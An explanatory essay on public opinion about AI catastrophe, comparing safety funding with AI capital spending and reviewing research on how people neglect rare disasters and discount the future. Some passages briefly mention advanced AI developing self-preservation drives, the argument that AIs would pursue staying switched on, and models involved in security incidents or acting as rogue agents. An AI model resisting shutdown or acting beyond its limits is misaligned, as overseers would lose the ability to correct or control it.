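# Public opinion on AI risk and the difficulty of paying to prevent unlikely catastrophes

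## What is the problem, and how much is spent on it now?

Some researchers and company heads who build artificial intelligence think more advanced versions could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Others in the field put the chance close to zero. Reducing the danger, if there is one, takes money or time. Other researchers have therefore joined computer scientists in studying the problem. Economists ask how much prevention is worth, while pollsters and political scientists ask whether the public wants it and whether governments would provide it if the public did.

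The world so far spends little on preventing an AI catastrophe. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the largest spenders on the data centres that train and run AI models, planned capital spending of as much as $725 billion for 2026, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. The main charitable funders of AI safety (work meant to make advanced AI less likely to do great harm) expected to give about $1.8 billion that year, based on adding up the entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. The British and American government institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities had combined regular budgets of roughly $90 million. Together, these figures give nearly $400 of planned capital spending for each dollar spent on prevention. Both sides of this ratio are rough, and it leaves out whatever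 the companies spend on safety themselves.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a society or the world, whether or not humanity survives it. Existential risks are the subset that threaten human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild.

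The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1% chance of an event that kills eight billion people has an expected loss of 80 million deaths. Cutting that chance to 0.5% saves 40 million lives in expectation. By this measure, the cut is worth as much as preventing a disaster that would otherwise be certain to kill 40 million people. This reasoning can justify spending money to prevent an event that will probably never happen. But it depends on how accurate the probability is, and for AI there is no record of past cases from which to estimate it.

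Prevention spending is money spent, or output given up, to make a disaster less likely. The lost output is easy to forget, and it doesn't appear in any accounts. For example, a company that holds back a finished model for three months of testing loses three months of sales, and its customers lose the benefits of using the model during that time. If governments or companies ever deliberately slowed AI development, the lost output could far exceed all grants and institute budgets.

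### How the warning reached the public

People have worried about machines taking control since the field of AI began. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect this to happen at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, and so on. For decades afterwards, few people worked on the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to more readers in 2014. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate from the Center for Effective Altruism that total spending on AI safety was still about $9 million in 2017.

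In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the reduction of the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement includes no probability or sum of money, which probably helped it attract signatures, because people who think the chance is 1% and people who think it is 50% can both sign.

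Ordinary people could also agree with the statement without much changing as a result. Rethink Priorities, a research group that runs surveys, polled Americans within days and estimated that 59% of adults agreed with it. In the same poll, an estimated 68% worried "only a little bit" at most about negative effects of AI in their daily lives. These answers are consistent because people can call an issue worrying when asked, even if it has low salience, meaning that it ranks low among the things they think about or vote on. Rethink Priorities cautioned that agreement with the statement might not carry over to support for particular policies.

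By the autumn of 2026, people with the power to act on AI risk were warning about it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called on the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could outrun human control, relying on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter at some length. The institute wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems, though it said it was highly uncertain about where things were heading. Burnham also said it was "unbelievable" how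 quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office in July. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda in 2027.

### How unlikely is it?

Many of the people who worry about AI catastrophe would disagree that its probability is low, though it is often described as a "low-probability, high-impact" event.

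Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, known in the field as "P(doom)", range from effectively zero to 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, at the low end and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at the high end. The blogger Scott Alexander collected a list of estimates, relayed by Rethink Priorities, that includes 2% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% from the philosopher William MacAskill and over 90% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to treat the problem as urgent. The list also includes a survey of AI researchers with a median estimate of around 5–10%. The research group AI Impacts ran the largest such survey among thousands of authors at a leading machine-learning conference. According to Field,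 roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

Some of these percentages refer to extinction and others to any "catastrophic outcome", often with no time frame. They are judgements, and no one has a method for checking them. Still, a median of 5% is far higher than the odds of a catastrophic asteroid strike. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at about one in ten for AI and about one in a million for asteroids and comets. If Ord is right about AI, the low level of spending is harder to explain than neglect of a rare event, since people routinely insure their houses against much smaller chances. On LeCun's view, $1.8 billion a year is already too much.

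To find out what lies behind the split, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that the risk deserves somebody's attention and that the loudest people exaggerate it. This position is probably common, but accounts of the debate that describe only its two extremes leave it out.

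The answers also fell into two clusters. One group of respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that the danger is overblown. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. Safety researchers strongly disagreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), compared with 2.9 for academics. Of the whole sample, 42% thought that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about.

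Field found that the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. About 63% of the sample knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. He suggests that communication should start by explaining the concepts clearly. But worry could just as easily lead to familiarity, because people who find a subject alarming are more likely to read about it than people who find it silly. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The survey does support the claim that the two camps disagree about what kind of thing a future AI would be, and a better probability estimate will not resolve that disagreement.

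### Counting the money

Most measurable spending on prevention comes from a small number of donors. The mid-2026 *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven of them and notes that its numbers are often best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
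| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Six smaller funders together | under $30M | $50–65M |

The 2025 column adds up to about $550 million, and the jump to $1.8 billion in 2026 is somewhat doubtful. The compiler got Longview's 2026 figure by doubling its figure for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess at how much of the $1 billion it plans to give to all causes will go to AI, and what it calls "AI resilience" includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. Coefficient Giving is expected to give $1 billion, as much as it reported giving to all causes in 2025. Some money is also counted twice, because one funder on the list gives to another. The 2025 total may leave out some money, because the $400 million for Coefficient Giving covers only the grants it made public.

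Nearly three quarters of the 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it can spend more on safety as the company's value grows. No legislature appropriated any of this money, and a change in public opinion would not obviously affect it.

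An older and much lower figure still circulates. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts world spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, without giving a source. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) Spending did grow quickly, since Longview alone more than doubled its giving between 2024 and 2025, but it seems more likely that the estimates count different things than that spending rose fivefold in a year. The post compares its $100 million with a calculation by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who finds that the United States could justify spending 1–8% of its output each year. From this, the post concludes that the country should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. Using the 2026 estimates instead of the $100 million lowers the multiple to roughly 150 to 800.

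Public money is scarcer. DSIT, the British science ministry, budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, without adjusting for inflation. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing that summer, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million would raise the institute's budget to about £90 million a year if spread over four years, or triple it for one year if spent all at once. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

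The American counterpart is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The government recently renamed the office from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). According to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in its last budget, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the centre. The centre's funding is about one eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

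The centre's funding may rise. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11 million now and says the administration has requested $28 million for fiscal 2027, although the same request would cut NIST's overall funding by more than half. A bipartisan draft bill from June would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, Tech Jack Solutions reports. In late November its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, still hoped to get it through the House before the new Congress sat in January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If it became law, the bill would only set a ceiling on funding, and Congress would have to approve the money separately.

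Not all of this is strictly prevention spending. Gates and Szakal list testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats among the American centre's tasks, but also speeding up innovation and spreading American AI abroad. The figures miss some government spending because they cover only two institutes. They omit similar bodies in other countries and university research that governments support through ordinary science grants.

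The largest unknown is how much the AI companies spend. They do not report safety spending separately in their accounts, and it is not clear how they would separate it if they tried, because getting a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. One of the few sums on record is a promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. Even if all the AI companies together spent $5 billion a year on preventing catastrophe, a number chosen without evidence, total prevention spending would be less than 1% of what the four largest builders planned to invest.

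The $725 billion is also an imperfect measure, because some of it pays for ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, for warehouses. A stricter measure of the rush to build AI would count only the increase from 2025, when the same four companies invested $410 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. That increase is about $315 billion, still more than 150 times the prevention total. The companies' plans have kept growing. After third-quarter results, their separate figures in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* added up to some $745 billion.

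### Asteroids and pandemics

Spending on other rare disasters suggests what governments will pay once they accept that a risk is real. For fiscal 2025, NASA asked Congress for about $277 million for planetary defence, which includes finding near-Earth asteroids and learning how to deflect one. That is 25 times the current budget of the American AI centre, though Ord considers asteroids about a hundred thousand times less likely than AI to end humanity's future. The figure excludes spending by Europe and Japan.

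Governments spend more on preparing for pandemics than on AI risk. In fiscal 2024 Congress provided roughly $2.8 billion for three federal programmes that develop, buy and stockpile vaccines, drugs and equipment. That total includes preparation for anthrax and nuclear attack as well as outbreaks, but excludes disease surveillance and most vaccine research. Britain's October package covers both AI and pandemics, with £100 million for the laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures.

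Public budgets don't match the probabilities given by Ord or others who worry about AI. They more closely match how much people agree about each danger and what to spend money on. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, hardly anyone disputes the resulting odds, and governments know they can buy telescopes. Pandemics have happened within living memory. Experts disagree about whether AI poses a danger, and those who think it does disagree about what to buy.

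### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for such low spending is that people do not believe the risk is real. If so, most people should tell pollsters that its probability is near zero, and spending should rise as belief in the risk grows.

A second possibility is that voters believe it but rank it low. Someone can sincerely agree that extinction from AI should be a global priority and still vote on rent, wages and hospitals, and there are hints of this in the 2023 poll. In that case, further warnings about the size of the danger would achieve little, because voters already accept that it is large. The
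issue would have to become more prominent in their minds when they vote.

Another possibility is that institutions do not act on what people want. Voters might care a good deal about a risk and still get nothing done about it, because a government pays for prevention now and gets no credit when a disaster doesn't happen, or because each country would rather let another one pay. If so, we would expect to see strong public demand but flat budgets.

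The last explanation is that the case for spending is disputed. The probability of an AI catastrophe might be negligible, as LeCun thinks. Or it might be large, but nobody knows how to reduce it by spending money, which is one way to read the AI Security Institute's letter. On either view, a small budget could be reasonable given current knowledge, and winning over voters or repairing institutions would only direct more money to work of uncertain value.

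## Why do people neglect rare disasters they have never experienced?

How seriously people take a danger depends partly on how they learned of it. Psychologists and economists have studied this mainly with gambles and insurance, because they can set the probability and watch what people do. Their findings appear to contradict each other. In some experiments people act as if a rare loss could not happen, and in others they pay several times the expected loss to avoid it. People could react either way to AI, which has not yet caused a catastrophe that anyone could remember.

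### Learning from experience

Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a disastrous flood each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. Its chance of going 20 years without one is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Now suppose many towns face this risk independently, and people estimate it only from what they have seen in those 20 years. In about four out of five towns, people would see no flood and conclude that floods don't happen there. In the rest, they would see at least one and estimate a yearly chance of 5% or more. The average estimate across all the towns would be about right, but every individual estimate would be wrong, and most would be too low.

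In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of the odds and payoffs. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press each one as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

One of the problems resembled a decision about insurance. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Among the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. In all six problems, the students who pressed the buttons chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, and the average gap between the groups was 36 percentage points.

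Most students stopped pressing early, after a median of 15 presses per problem across the two buttons, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability predicted. This affected their choices. When the rare outcome was the bad one, students who had seen it less often than expected took the gamble containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest.

Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that sampling error could explain the gap. Someone who presses a button only a few times will probably see too few rare outcomes, so they could neglect those outcomes even if they weigh what they see correctly. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. The dispute matters for theories of choice but makes little difference for disasters, since either account could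 explain why a person who has never seen a flood neglects floods. The scale of the experiment is a bigger problem. Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, the least likely outcome had a probability of 2.5%, and each point was worth two cents.

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used these findings to explain why climate change alarmed scientists more than the public. She argued that people protect themselves when they feel worried, and that personal experience worries them more than statistics do. People also give more weight to recent events. A rare event usually hasn't happened lately, so most of the time people give it less weight than its probability warrants, but they give it too much just after it happens. In 2006, people in many regions could still rarely notice serious effects of warming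 for themselves.

Experience can also make experts calmer than the public. Weber's example is a childhood vaccine after which about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. Some parents refuse the vaccine when they read this. A doctor has the same number but also remembers thousands of uneventful injections, and recommends it. (Doctors also think about public health, as Weber notes, so experience is only part of the reason.)

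### Flood insurance after a flood

People can also learn from other people's disasters, if those disasters come easily to mind. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein repeats their example that seeing a house on fire probably raises a person's estimate of the risk more than reading about a fire in the local paper.

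American flood insurance is a good test outside the laboratory. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it when a house floods. Official maps show which properties lie in a flood plain, and most communities have decades of records. Homeowners could therefore have already looked up most of what they learn from another flood.

People buy more flood insurance after their community floods. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) tracked communities across the United States before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood and peaked a year later at 9% above its pre-flood level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. The same rise and fall followed when a community flooded again. Expensive floods had about the same effect as less expensive ones.

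Television seems to have spread the effect to places that did not flood. In communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose about a third as much as they did in the flooded community, regardless of distance from the flood. Local stations ran about three times as many flood stories when a large flood hit their market. Homeowners responded just as strongly when the flooded community's flood history was unlike their own, even though such a flood was a poor guide to their risk.

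Availability could explain why flood insurance purchases rise after a flood and then fall back, but so could other explanations. Residents may forget past floods, or people who remember them may move away and be replaced by newcomers who never knew of them. Gallagher found mixed evidence on migration. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but counties with many new arrivals did not differ clearly from the rest. He had only community totals, so he could not tell whether the households that bought insurance were the ones that later dropped it. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) reports a similar short-lived rise in Georgia, using data from 1978 to 2010.

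The 9% rise was also fairly small. Americans held only about 5.5 million flood policies in 2007, so even after the rise, most homes in flooded communities were almost certainly still without flood insurance.

### Treating a small chance as zero

Some people ignore a risk even when they know its exact probability, so lack of experience can't explain every case of neglect. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, with a probability that ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was four cents. At that probability, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than four cents. The same split appeared when the researchers raised the loss to $40 at a 1% probability, and it persisted through 50 rounds.

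If half of a group would pay nothing for protection and the other half would pay twice the expected loss, the average amount they would pay equals the expected loss. That average looks rational, even though nobody in the group would pay it.

People may ignore risks whose probability falls below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) offers this as one explanation for why people in a series of laboratory studies bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. This preference is strange because large losses are the ones people can least afford. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes people who assume that a disaster "will not happen to me", in effect treating its probability as zero or nearly zero.

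Ignoring a rare loss can be reasonable for one person. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, point out that finding out the true probability takes effort, which may put people off buying insurance even at a favourable price. In Sunstein's example, an individual might do best to ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but the same risk deserves a government's attention if 200 million people face it. The government should then expect 400 people to suffer the harm.

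People also find it hard to tell small probabilities apart. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, the average premium people would pay for insurance was the same whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. It also barely changed between 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000. Each person saw only one probability, and any of these numbers looks small on its own. But comparison does not always help. In an older survey that Sunstein cites, the same people saw several different risks of death, and over 40% still offered the same amount for each.

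Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge such differences, including other risks on the same scale that they already have some feeling for. They used deaths in car accidents as one comparison.

### When people overreact

Other research finds that people give unlikely events too much weight. The best-known account is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles with stated odds. The theory replaces the probability in the expected-loss calculation with a "decision weight", which is too large for unlikely outcomes and too small for likely ones.

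In the Haifa students' insurance problem, a 10% chance of losing 32 points is equivalent to a loss of 3.2 points. Someone who gave that chance a weight of 0.15 would treat it as a loss of 4.8 points and give up 3 points to avoid it. Someone who gave it a weight of 0.05 would treat it as a loss of 1.6 points and take the gamble. These weights are made up for illustration, but the two groups of students did lean in these two directions.

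Prospect theory describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. Weber suggests the cause is attention. If a chart shows a likely outcome next to an unlikely one, people may spend about as long thinking about each, and so weigh them more equally than they should.

How people judge a risk also depends on the kind of harm. The psychologist Paul Slovic mapped 81 hazards by how people rated them on 15 characteristics, and found that the ratings clustered into two main factors. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed catastrophic and uncontrollable, such as nuclear fallout and nerve gas. The other was how unknown a hazard seemed, which was high for new technologies and for dangers like radiation that can harm people without their noticing.

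People may think less about probability when they have strong feelings about an outcome. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee proposed that the weight people give an outcome departs further from its true probability when the outcome stirs emotion. In their main experiment, as Sunstein describes it, they asked people to imagine a study with some chance of a $20 penalty, or of a short, painful electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For the cash penalty, the median answer was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. The expected losses were $0.20 and $19.80, so people overpaid at the low probability and slightly underpaid at the high one, as prospect theory predicts. For the shock, the probability made far less difference to what people would pay.

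Sunstein argues that when people have strong emotions about an outcome, they focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, some Americans refused to fly even though they accepted that the risk was tiny. He worries that governments will respond to such fears with expensive regulation that does little good. Reassurance may not help either. He cites studies in which people grew more concerned after discussing an unlikely risk, even though most of what they heard was that it was negligible.

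### Reconciling the findings

Differences in how people learned about the risk explain much of the conflict. Those who rely on experience usually neglect a rare event, because it usually hasn't happened to them, but they overreact when it has just happened. Those who read a probability tend to give it too much weight unless they dismiss it, as the people who bid zero for insurance apparently did.

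It is less clear why some people take a described risk seriously and others ignore it. Weber suggested, as a hypothesis worth testing, that Slovic's two factors might decide this, so that people would overweight a risk that seemed dreadful or strange and ignore one that seemed ordinary. But these factors can't fully explain the difference. McClelland and colleagues' subjects all faced the same ordinary loss of a few dollars, and they still divided in this way. Nuclear waste should frighten people, yet *High Stakes Decision Making* notes that many residents of places where a waste facility might go dismiss the risk as negligible. People's responses must depend on the person as well as the hazard, perhaps including whether they have other reasons to want the risk to be small.

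Sunstein thinks people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" instead of judging how likely harm is. If so, indifferent people and alarmed people are both avoiding the question of probability, and a single vivid event might quickly move a person from one state to the other.

### Predictions for AI

Nobody has experienced a catastrophe caused by AI, just as people in some towns have never experienced a flood. Nobody could learn from human extinction, because nobody would survive it. But people do use chatbots for recipes and summaries without anything terrible happening, much like a doctor who has given thousands of injections without incident. This might make frequent users fear AI less. Field's survey seems to conflict with that, since his most worried respondents knew the most about the arguments for AI risk. But both patterns could hold, because knowing the arguments is different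 from using AI.

People who hear from experts about the danger of AI are learning from description, and the insurance experiments suggest that they would divide into those who dismiss it and those who worry a great deal. If people barely distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, or a 1% chance of a shock from a 99% chance, then much of the experts' argument over whether the risk is 2% or 20% may make no difference to the public.

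The effect of expert disagreement is less clear. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes a high-stakes insurance experiment in which some people learned the exact probability of a loss and others got only a vague idea of it. Those given the vague probability were less likely to refuse to pay anything, and those willing to pay offered more. This suggests that uncertainty about AI should make people more willing to pay for prevention. Kunreuther and Pauly's argument suggests the opposite. A homeowner can check a flood map, but no amount of reading will settle the probability of an AI catastrophe, so many people may sensibly decide not to look into it.

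Gallagher's results suggest that a serious AI accident would raise concern for some years, even among people it did not harm, and that the concern would then fade. They also suggest that people would not look closely at how relevant the accident was to the larger danger. Researchers can check this against polls taken before and after real incidents.

These experiments involved small sums of money, floods, chemical plants and imaginary electric shocks, so applying their results to AI is an extrapolation. The results are compatible with the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll. Americans may have endorsed the warning about extinction because they accepted its description of the risk, and worried little from day to day because they relied on their own experience, though rarely thinking about AI risk would also explain these answers. A better test would be to describe the same AI catastrophe to several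 groups, give each group a different probability, and ask what people would pay to prevent it. The groups should give similar answers if people neglect probability, but if people ignore risks below some threshold, the share who would pay nothing should rise sharply as the probability falls.

Researchers infer decision weights from people's choices, and these weights can differ from what people believe. Asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is would therefore not be enough to learn how much it counts in their decisions. Someone might honestly tell a pollster that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and still live and vote as if it were zero.

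Still, a 5% chance is not very small by the standards of these experiments. McClelland and colleagues found the split in bids at 1%, while at higher probabilities the average bid was close to the expected loss. If the public believed a 5% figure, the insurance results suggest that people would support a fair amount of spending on prevention, perhaps too much. Either most people do not believe the figure, or something other than the probability weakens their response, such as how far off the harm seems.

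## Why do distance in time and the number of victims count for so little?

Many people give human extinction a fairly high probability, so disbelief cannot fully explain why societies spend so little on preventing it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked small online samples in the United States and China how likely humanity was to die out within about a century, from any cause. The median answer was 5% among the Americans and 15% among the Chinese. Of the Americans, 92% thought humanity could lower the risk at least slightly, and the median respondent wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on doing so.

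The median respondent among the same Americans said the probability of extinction would have to reach 30% before preventing it became the very highest priority of governments and society. With eight billion people alive, a 30% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 2.4 billion lives. Spread over a century, that is 24 million deaths a year, about two fifths of the number who now die each year from all causes.

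People might set the bar there because the harm seems remote, or because eight billion deaths do not feel much worse than eight million. Researchers have studied both tendencies, mostly by asking people about smaller stakes.

### Putting less weight on later

Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than the same one today. Paul Samuelson proposed the standard economic model, exponential discounting, in 1937. In this model, the weight shrinks by the same proportion every year. A loss of size A that is D years away counts today as V = A/(1 + r)^D, where r is the yearly discount rate.

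Another formula often fits people's choices better: V = A/(1 + kD), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. This is hyperbolic discounting. If k is 0.25 a year, moving a loss from now to next year divides it by 1.25, which cuts its weight by 20%. Moving it from year 10 to year 11 takes it from A/3.5 to A/3.75, a cut of only about 7%. The two formulas start out together and then separate:

| Delay | Exponential, r = 0.25 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 |
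| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 80% | 80% |
| 10 years | 11% | 29% |
| 11 years | 9% | 27% |
| 50 years | 0.001% | 7% |

A hyperbolic discounter gives the far future more weight than an exponential one does, but tends to put things off. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 12 one year later. Ten years before the payment, the cost counts as 10/3.5, or 2.9, and the loss as 12/3.75, or 3.2, so the person plans to pay. When the payment is due, the cost counts as 10 and the loss as 12/1.25, or 9.6, so the person decides not to. Someone who discounted exponentially at 25% would have refused both times. A country of hyperbolic discounters might sincerely favour starting prevention in a few years, but not now.

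In a 1981 experiment, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue convert these answers into yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

Such rates probably don't apply to disasters, though they would make almost any distant disaster negligible if they did. Thaler's subjects treated $3,000 now as equal to $4,000 in a year, a rate of only 29%. They also discounted losses far less than gains, and in many other studies a good share of people preferred to get a loss over with. A catastrophe is a very large loss, so on this evidence people should discount it less than most things. Hyperbolic discounting may also matter mainly over short delays. When Frederick and colleagues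 left out studies with average delays of a year or less, they found no sign that discount rates kept falling as delays grew.

Some of what looks like impatience is doubt about whether the later reward will arrive. In a Dutch experiment, 82% of people preferred 100 florins now to 110 florins in a month. When the researchers turned both payments into 50% chances, so that the earlier one was no longer certain, only 39% chose it.

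Most of these experiments involve people receiving money. Hardisty and Weber (2009) warned in *Discounting Future Green* that little was known about whether the findings applied to anything else.

### Other people's futures

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed 3,000 American households and found that the typical respondent valued saving one life now as much as saving six in 25 years, or 45 in 100 years. These answers imply a discount rate of about 7% a year over 25 years and 4% a year over 100 years.

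Shane Frederick, the first author of the review of discounting, doubted that such answers showed indifference to future people. In a 2003 study he asked the question in several ways and got widely different results. In one version, voters and students chose between a programme that would save 300 lives in their own generation and one that would save 100 in each of three generations: their own, their children's and their grandchildren's. They chose the even split 80% of the time. Many of his other versions also showed no preference for people living now.

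The wording matters partly because it can raise doubts about the programme. Someone who hears about lives saved in 100 years may wonder whether the programme will last that long, or whether better medicine would save those people anyway. A ratio of 45 to 1 could then reflect these doubts as much as a low value placed on the lives. But people may choose the even split because it looks fair, without thinking about the future at all.

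For *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) surveyed a random sample of nearly 10,000 British adults. Some chose among three health policies that would each save six million lives. When one policy divided the lives equally between generations, only 13% chose the policy that did most for their own generation. When the researchers replaced the equal split with a policy that saved one million, two million and three million lives in successive generations, that share rose to 23%, but about half chose the replacement. When the question was about preventing disastrous floods, around three in ten favoured their own generation.

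People give up nothing by agreeing with a survey statement, and children and grandchildren are easier to care about than strangers in the year 2500. Still, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people dismiss a harm because it would happen after they die.

### Good reasons to discount

Economists and philosophers disagree about when it is justified to discount future harms. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) argued that governments had no good reason to give a harm less weight just because it would come later. At a discount rate of 10%, one of his examples, a single death today counts as much as about 190 million deaths 200 years from now.

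The same problem arises among people alive now. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) considers a rule that discounts people's wellbeing by 3% a year, with 25 years between generations. Under this rule, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Few voters would accept that if someone explained it plainly.

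Other reasons for discounting depend on what happens as time passes. Money invested elsewhere would earn a return. People may be richer later, so losing a given sum would hurt them less. Some other disaster may strike first, making the precaution pointless. These are good reasons, but they don't all apply to AI, because greater wealth doesn't make death any less bad.

Uncertainty is probably the best reason to spend less on a distant AI danger, because research done today may be useless for systems that nobody has designed yet. But someone who has already lowered their estimate of the research's benefits for this reason shouldn't discount them again because the future is uncertain, since that would count the same uncertainty twice. The choice of discount rate matters much more for climate policy, where costs and benefits can fall generations apart.

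### Two thousand birds or 200,000

People show scope insensitivity when they value preventing a large harm hardly more than preventing a small one. In the best-known example, published in 1993, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88.

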